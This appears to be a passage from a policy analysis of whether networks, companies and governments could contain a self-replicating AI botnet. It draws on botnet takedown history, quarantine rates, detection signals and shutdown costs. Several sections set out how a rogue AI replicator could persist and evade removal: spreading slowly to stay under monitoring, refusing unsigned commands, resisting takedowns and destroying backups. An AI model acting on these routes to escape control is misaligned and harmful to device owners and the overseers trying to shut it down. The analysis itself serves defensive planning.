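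The worm that Guan and colleagues built gives a rough idea of what an AI can do on better machines. It gained about three machines a day in a network of 33, which is equivalent to a *b* of about 0.5 when it held eight machines and about 0.36 when it held sixteen. Both values exceed the rate of loss in homes that received no notice, but not the rate under quarantine. They are also optimistic, because the experiment heavily favoured the worm.

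These limits could be much looser for a hybrid of AI and conventional code, because its *b* could be closer to Mirai's. Daily cleaning would then matter much less than the number of devices vulnerable to the method.

### Conficker after its operators had gone

Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows PCs from November 2008, shows how long infections can last on machines that nobody looks after. Each infected PC tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names every day for instructions. From early 2009 an industry group registered or blocked those names, which cut nearly all the bots off from their operators. The group made small mistakes twice in March, and each time the operators updated part of the botnet.

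The Conficker worm kept spreading after its operators lost control of it. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* (2010) put the number of infected machines at more than 6 million a year later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records of the blocked domain names to track infections in 62 countries until September 2014. The number peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the operators lost control. Nearly a million machines were still infected about six years after the worm appeared.

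In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 0.9 per cent a week after the peak, or 37 per cent a year, and took about a year and a half to halve. Mirai infections whose owners were not notified halved in less than three days, so Conficker declined roughly 200 times more slowly. This is partly because Conficker survived restarts, switched off Windows updates and blocked the websites of security companies. It also reinfected some of the machines that owners had cleaned, so the 37 per cent is a net decline.

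Countries with national centres for cleaning up botnets, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, did not do visibly better than others. In many countries Conficker infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they ran on, so the owners were probably people who rarely replaced or maintained their computers. Those computers also picked up other infections. About 15 per cent of the addresses with a GameOver Zeus infection in late 2014 also had Conficker, though the share was 6 per cent when Asghari and colleagues compared the two lists day by day.

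Conficker's operators did not control a million machines for six years. The machines were infected, but nobody could send them commands. An AI botnet might not have this weakness. The Korea Times quotes Anthropic's warning that a replicator would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". A copy that carries its own model could keep choosing targets without commands, even after losing contact with every other machine. However, Conficker lasted partly because it used so few of its hosts' resources. A program that runs an AI model all day slows its host down, and even a careless owner may then restart or replace the machine.

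The equation is useful for comparing capture with cleaning over a few weeks, but it cannot forecast how large a botnet will be in a year. Asghari and colleagues tried similar epidemic models on Conficker and rejected them because the models use constant rates, while the actual rates changed over six years. For some countries, quite different rates fitted the data equally well.

### Removal by court order

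When owners do nothing, a court can let the police act for them. Since December 2016, US rules have allowed one judge to authorise the FBI to access infected computers in many parts of the country at once.

In April 2021 the FBI used a court order to delete backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not removed them. It didn't patch the servers or search them for other malicious software. In August 2023 the FBI took over the command system of QakBot, a botnet of more than 700,000 PCs, including over 200,000 in the United States. It then sent the machines a program that uninstalled the malware. Microsoft saw criminals trying to spread a new version that December. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had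 found that the program would delete itself on command.

The closest case to household devices is a botnet of routers in the United States that Chinese hackers used to hide attacks on infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of them and changed their settings to stop them from rejoining, but restarting a router undid the change and left it open to infection again. Many of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued patches for them. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the hackers were rebuilding the botnet with similar equipment.

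A single removal reduces *I* but leaves *b*, *g* and *N* unchanged. Suppose the botnet in the first example has levelled off at 4 million machines and the police clean 90 per cent of them in a day. It would recover to half its old size in 24 days and to 90 per cent in 48. To keep the botnet small, defenders have to repeat the removal or close the way in.

QakBot and PlugX were also convenient targets because police could use the malware's own controls to remove it, as they did with Emotet. Police could not do this to a swarm that accepts only signed orders unless they obtained the signing key. Agents could also resist during the removal, as human operators have tried to do. When the FBI took over a Chinese botnet of about 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices in September 2024, the operators tried to move their bots to new servers and flooded the FBI's servers with traffic. They gave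 up after the FBI found the new servers too.

### Machines that change hands

A machine freed from one botnet can quickly end up in another. In August 2025, US authorities charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running a botnet that had knocked the social media site X offline, and cut off his control of it. Other criminals then put up to 95,000 of the freed machines to use, according to Jacobs, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, said they tried to seize the machines "as fast as possible". Another botnet, Aisuru, got more than a quarter of them, or about 24,000 if the total was 95,000. That would be about 8 per cent of the 300,000 machines that KrebsOnSecurity attributed to Aisuru that October.

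The takedown had removed the operator but not the weakness, so the devices remained in *N* for other attackers. An AI botnet could also take over devices freed this way, and might well notice sooner than human criminals that a rival had lost its machines. But other criminals could evict the AI botnet too, as Mirai evicted its rivals. A rival who evicts a bot has the same effect on *g* as an owner who cleans the device, except that the rival may then close the opening to keep the device.

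### Neglected machines and defended ones

The evidence so far concerns machines whose owners are barely aware of the infection. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, who observed 17 customers of an internet provider trying to clean infected devices, expect many consumer devices to remain vulnerable, often without their owners' knowledge. These owners don't deliberately remove the infection, and the botnet's losses are scattered, since one family unplugging its TV box doesn't affect the box next door.

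Hospitals, banks and cloud companies have to act when an intruder does damage, because they lose service or money. They also keep copies of their systems and data that they can restore. Many American banks take part in Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which they save customers' account data every night to a vault separate from their own network. Cloud companies routinely delete virtual servers and create new ones from a master copy. An intruder who controls only a running server may therefore lose it even if nobody has noticed the break-in. To stay, the intruder has to get into the master copy or the account used to manage it.

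A slow rebuild can still remove an intruder. Ireland's public health service lost most of its computer systems to ransomware on 14 May 2021, eight weeks after criminals first infected one of its PCs. The service shut down its whole network that day, which cut off the criminals' access. They handed over a key to unlock the data within a week, but the service did not finish restoring its servers until September, and patients suffered for months.

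Owners need a clean copy to restore their systems. Maersk replaced its 49,000 infected machines in about ten days after NotPetya, but *Wired* reported that it had lost nearly every copy of the directory that controls what each user may do on its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. An intruder with weeks of access could look for such copies and destroy them first, as ransomware gangs now regularly try to do. That would make the damage worse and the recovery longer, but it would do little to help the intruder stay, since an organisation that has lost everything will set up new systems from scratch.

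A botnet appears able to break into new companies faster than it would be evicted from old ones. Mandiant reported that in the break-ins it investigated in 2024, the median time from entry to discovery was 11 days. If every discovery led to immediate eviction, the botnet would lose half of its companies every 11 days. To keep its numbers steady, it would have to break into one new company every 16 days for each one it held. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, the UK's simulated company, took less than a day.

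The assumption that the botnet loses machines independently and at a constant rate fails badly here. A company that finds an intruder on one computer starts to search all the others, so a botnet with 5,000 machines there could lose them all at once. Security companies also share what they learn, so one victim's discovery can expose an intruder everywhere, as it did in the SolarWinds case. The 11-day figure covers human intruders, most of whom attacked one organisation at a time, and it includes gangs who revealed themselves by demanding a ransom.

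A botnet of neglected devices could plausibly last for years, and it would be enough for repeated floods of traffic, fraud and hiding the source of other attacks. To control payments, hospitals or cloud platforms, the botnet would have to hold defended machines, and nothing in the record suggests that an intruder can keep those for long once the owner is determined to rebuild. The most likely outcome is a lasting base of neglected devices from which AI agents repeatedly break into companies, do damage and are thrown out. The damage could be extremely expensive without the botnet gaining sustained control of anything important.

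### What nobody has measured

The two rates for an AI botnet facing real opposition remain unknown. Guan and colleagues let their worm run for seven days, but nobody tried to remove it. Anthropic's replication test had no owners opposing it either, and Freedom Bunker quotes the company as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success". *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* included defending agents, which often won, but it tested attacks on a simulated network, not whether a replicator could hold the network for weeks. RepliBench, the UK AISI test suite, covers persistence through separate tasks.

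No public experiment appears to have tested an AI replicator against active defenders for several weeks. Such a test would need to record captures and evictions separately, because a botnet that stays at 1,000 machines all month may be losing none or replacing half of them every day. It would also need to include owners who can patch and rebuild their machines, because a replicator that can recapture a restarted camera within minutes may be unable to get back into a server restored from a clean copy.

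## Could networks, companies and governments together shut it down?

Owners will not remove an infection they never notice, so organisations that can act for many owners at once have to do much of the work, but each controls only part of the internet.

| Who | What they can do | Speed once they know | Legal authority | Limit at a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Block some kinds of traffic; quarantine or suspend a customer | Minutes to hours | Customer contracts; security exceptions in telecoms law | Reaches only its own customers |
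| Cloud or AI provider | Freeze accounts, stop rented machines, refuse requests to a model | Minutes | Terms of service; government orders | Acts worldwide, but only on its own service |
| Device maker | Send an update or switch off a function | Hours to weeks | Terms of sale; product safety and security law | Reaches any country, if the device accepts its updates |
| Domain registry (keeps the list of names under an ending such as .com) | Suspend or redirect a name | Hours to days | Contracts; court orders | Controls only its own ending |
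| National response team | Warn owners, pass on lists of infected addresses, coordinate the others | Hours | Mostly advisory; some can give orders to government bodies | No authority abroad |
| Court, with police | Order companies to act; authorise removal from private machines | Days or weeks to prepare | Criminal and civil law | Needs other states' help, which can take months |

German law lets an internet provider restrict or block an infected customer's connection if the customer doesn't fix the problem promptly. EU rules generally forbid providers from blocking traffic, but make an exception for protecting the security of networks and customers' devices.

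Device makers can go further by sending updates that disable the devices themselves. After some Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire in 2016, Samsung sent an update to stop the phones still in use in the United States from charging. The mobile operator Verizon at first refused to pass it on, because customers might need the phones in an emergency. An unbranded TV box may have no maker able to send such an update.

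In October 2020 Microsoft used a US court order and the help of hosting companies to attack the TrickBot botnet. Within about a week, Microsoft reported that they had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. Seven of the other eight were compromised IoT devices, which no hosting company could shut down. TrickBot survived, and a year later it helped revive another botnet, Emotet.

Borders slow this work down. A US government review in 2013 found that foreign requests for evidence took about ten months on average. The roughly 80 countries in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime run 24-hour contact points for urgent requests, but China and Russia are not members. Borders also limited the removal of the spying program PlugX, which the security company Sekoia offered to delete from infected machines in any country that agreed. According to Sekoia, 34 countries asked for data on their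 infections, but only about ten had the legal arrangements for removal.

AI providers can act faster than any court. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic disabled both for every user worldwide to make sure it complied, according to the Indian outlet Asianet News. The government cited national security, while Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) blames an old political grudge. A single government can therefore take a hosted model away from everyone almost at once, but it can't do this to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

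Providers also have to recognise which accounts to close. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese AI companies used more than 24,000 fake accounts to send Claude 16 million queries. If an agent needs 500 calls per target, that many queries would be enough for 32,000 targets. Requests to break into computers are probably easier to recognise than the ordinary-looking questions in that case, but a provider can't count on stopping every fake account early.

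### What a replicator would give away

In its October study, Anthropic suggested that defenders could watch for large transfers of model files, unusual communication between devices, and scanning for new victims, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, moving the files and running a model divided across devices would create so much traffic that it would be "very easy to detect".

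That seems too confident for TV boxes. Each of the 15 boxes in Anthropic's test needed about 0.9 GB of the model, and streaming a film in 4K takes about 7 GB an hour, so downloading a share looks much like streaming eight minutes of film. Uploading one is more suspicious, because a TV box normally uploads very little. The boxes also have to exchange intermediate results while the model runs. If that takes 6 KB per token at each step, a box whose group produces 0.25 tokens a second would send about 130 MB a day, roughly as much data as a minute of 4K film. That is a small amount, but it is very unusual for a TV box to stay in constant contact with boxes in other people's homes.

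Tom's Hardware adds that captured devices could download the weights from a public repository instead of from one another. This would hide part of the traffic between homes, but it would give the repository's owner a record of the downloads and a chance to refuse them.

Power use is a much stronger sign of a hijacked machine in data centres than in homes. A TV box working hard all day might draw an extra 5 watts, which costs its owner a few cents. A server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, equal to the extra draw of 2,000 such boxes, and its owner measures both the power and each chip's workload.

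If providers acted automatically on a fairly accurate detector, they could still act against far more healthy homes than infected ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 10,000 have an infected device. A detector that catches 90 per cent of infections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy homes will flag 9,000 infected homes and 99,900 healthy ones. If the provider also requires a second, independent sign with the same accuracy, it will flag 8,100 infected homes and about 1,000 healthy ones. Requiring several signs is therefore worth missing a few more infections, although real signs are seldom fully independent. The provider also has to record which machines its customers contact, and many customers would object to that.

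### Why spreading quietly is difficult

According to TechRadar, Anthropic argues that a replicator has to choose between speed and stealth, which favours defenders. To spread faster, it has to send more model files and probe more devices, which gives network monitoring more chances to detect it.

The replicator could spread more slowly to reduce its traffic, but if it spread too slowly, ordinary cleaning would remove copies faster than it made new ones, and it would die out. In homes that got no notice of a Mirai infection, the botnet lost about a quarter of its devices a day at the median rate. A replicator with the same losses would have to double at least once every 2.8 days to avoid shrinking. If each group of 15 TV boxes passed the full 13 GB model to a new group that often, it would send about 4.7 GB a day on average.

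On neglected machines, a replicator can spread much more slowly, and so be harder to detect, without dying out. The number of Conficker infections took about a year and a half to halve in the median country, so a replicator that lasted as long could copy itself once a year and still grow. If defenders clean devices more often, the replicator has to spread faster to make up for its losses, which makes the remaining infections easier to find. Nobody has tested this argument against real network monitoring.

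### Is there really nothing to switch off?

Anthropic says a replicator would have no central point to shut off, The Korea Times reports. This claim is strongest for a replicator that carries its own model, since seizing one server or arresting one person leaves the other copies running. Zhengxiong Li, the Colorado computer scientist, agrees that such a system might be difficult to contain, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems but also to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

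The claim doesn't hold for a replicator that relies on a model API, because the API provider can cut off its access. It also doesn't hold for the kind of botnet Michael Bailey expects, which would depend on the relatively few machines running its model.

Even a replicator with no central controller has to use other people's networks. A 2010 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used spam records to locate infected computers and found that about half were on the networks of 50 internet providers. IoT infections may be distributed differently, but if they are similarly concentrated, a few dozen companies could quarantine much of a botnet without finding what controls it. Bailey told Engadget that the right response looks like what security staff have long done, such as patching, isolation and good passwords.

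Anthropic is therefore right that no single action would end a well-designed weight-based replicator, though suppressing one may still be possible. Coordinating fifty providers is harder than shutting down one server, but far easier than coordinating millions of households.

### Cutting off devices, regions and countries

If quarantine failed, governments could order much broader disconnection. The mildest version would cut off a class of device, such as one make of TV box. A mobile operator can do this fairly precisely, because each phone sends the network an identifying number. A home internet provider can usually identify only the household's router, so it would have to block the kind of traffic the devices use or cut off the whole home. Losing every TV box of one make would do a country little harm, but if the infected devices included payment terminals or hospital equipment, cutting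 them off might do more damage than the botnet.

Some governments can disconnect a whole country from the internet. Egypt's government did so during the protests of January 2011, when it ordered providers to stop announcing their routes. Nearly all of Egypt's networks went offline within an hour and stayed offline for about five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million, or $18 million a day, not counting the wider losses to businesses that depended on the internet.

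Countries with many connections to the outside world would find it harder to cut themselves off. In 2012 the network monitoring company Renesys counted 61 countries and territories with only one or two companies connecting them to the outside world, and 32, including the United States, with more than 40. British law lets ministers have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security. A 1934 US law lets the president close wire communications during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet.

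Cutting a country's foreign links would also leave its infected machines able to reach one another. The cut would hamper a botnet that depended on a foreign server, but replicators carrying their own model could keep spreading inside the country while its engineers lost access to foreign help.

The best-known estimates of shutdown costs come from formulas, not company accounts. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, put the cost of the major shutdowns that governments ordered in 2024 at $7.7 billion. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $2.36 per person for each day of a shutdown. An accidental failure in 2022 at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, suggests a higher figure. It cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day, and the monitoring group NetBlocks estimated the loss at about 142 million Canadian dollars, or roughly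 9 US dollars per customer.

At those two rates, cutting off a billion people would cost between $2.4 billion and $9 billion a day. The total would reach $200 billion, the lower end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions", after 12 weeks at the lower rate and a little over three weeks at the higher one. A long shutdown could therefore cost as much as the attack it was meant to stop. These figures are probably too low for a very large shutdown, because Egyptian and Canadian businesses could still rely on a working internet elsewhere.

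### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, examined what a government could do about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose three measures that a state could in principle take quickly and without other states' agreement: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and the use of specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none of them is reliable and that all three could cause enormous collateral damage.

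The internet has no central off switch, so shutting it down worldwide would require tens of thousands of networks to disconnect from one another. Disabling the domain name system would soon stop most people from reaching websites, but bots that contact one another by numerical address could continue. It would therefore harm ordinary users more than it would harm a peer-to-peer botnet.

The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth. A US test in 1962, about 400 kilometres up, put out street lights in Hawaii some 1,400 kilometres away. The effect on modern electronics varies with distance, wiring and shielding. A pulse might wreck a region's power grid but leave the AI running in a protected data centre with its own generators, and it would destroy equipment that people needed for repairs. The measure would be far out of proportion to a botnet that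 commits fraud and floods websites, and Vermeer had a much more dangerous AI in mind when discussing it.

The third measure is to send a second AI to attack the first. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* calls this a "hunter-killer" AI. A similar attempt came in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows PCs and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia entered people's computers without permission and spread so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including part of the US Navy's. A defensive AI could be more careful, but it would still have to break into the same varied devices as the botnet, and its makers would need to be sure they could stop it. Defensive agents that stay on networks whose owners have agreed to host them avoid most of these problems, and tests on simulated networks have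 shown that they can work.

### Repair needs the network too

Disconnection also hinders repair, because owners download patches, administrators log in from home, and engineers call one another over the internet. During the Rogers failure, the company's engineers lost access to their network management system because it ran over the network that had failed. Many staff couldn't call one another until they got SIM cards from competitors. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a mistake disconnected its data centres for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down.

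Machines can stay infected while they are offline. A replicator that has saved its files and can start with the device will resume when the power returns. The example botnet has 4 million machines and, without new captures, loses half of them every 5 days. A week's shutdown that stopped all spreading but didn't disturb cleaning would leave it with 1.5 million. After the network came back, the botnet would return to 90 per cent of its old size in about 29 days. If owners cleaned only half as fast because they had no downloads, 2.5 million machines would remain, and the recovery would take about 19 days.

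A short, local disconnection still helps if defenders are ready to use the time. A company can take one building offline, rebuild its computers from backups and reconnect them one by one. A country would need patches on discs or local servers, a phone system that works without the internet and people able to visit machines that don't restart properly. Few governments have prepared for this on a national scale.

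### States that have to trust each other's warnings

A botnet's machines may be in a hundred countries, and their location does not reveal who controls them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack, at first without knowing who was behind it. About a week later in the game, the organisers told them uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND concluded that governments would need to identify the source correctly to shape an international response. If they guessed wrong, they could retaliate against a country that was itself a victim.

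The United States and China have begun to address this danger. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on what it calls super intelligence and a separate channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Arab48, an Arabic news site, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A spreading replicator would be an out-of-control agent, and might at first look like a cyberattack by such a group. But the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

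Progress since then has been modest. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in a November speech that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development on 12 November.

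Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He suggested that one trigger could be an agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would be much more useful against a self-replicating botnet, because one that doubles every three days grows to about 1,000 times its size in a month, and quarantine may be too late by the time a hospital shuts down.

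The channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and China's cooperation matters because Chinese companies make GLM-5.2 and many cheap devices. But the channel would do little to clean up infected devices in homes. Most of Kimwolf's infections, for instance, were outside China, where local internet providers would have to do the cleanup.

### Preparations that would remove machines fastest

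In homes, the removal rate would probably rise most if internet providers had better information about infections. In the Mirai trial, the removal rate was 0.25 a day without notice and 0.64 under quarantine. At those rates, quarantining only the tenth of infections that the provider's reports covered would give an average of about 0.29, and a botnet could survive by doubling every 2.4 days. If providers found and quarantined nine tenths, the average would be about 0.60 and the botnet would have to double every 1.2 days. Response teams could supply some of this information by combining reports from many networks and sending them to providers hourly instead of daily.

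Providers also need enough staff to answer the calls, and a law that protects them when they quarantine someone in good faith. Business lines have the most room for improvement, because they lost only 8 per cent of their infections a day. Providers are reluctant to disconnect a company, so the quarantine would have to isolate the infected device and let the rest of the office keep working.

Automatic updates would do more to keep cleaned devices from rejoining the botnet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will generally require makers to provide security updates for at least five years. The requirement will help only as people replace their old devices.

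Cloud services and AI providers can cut off access in minutes, so the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. They could agree in advance on what evidence justifies freezing an account, who can decide at night, and how to warn competitors that the same swarm may come to them next. A direct contact between Hugging Face and OpenAI might have saved three days in July.
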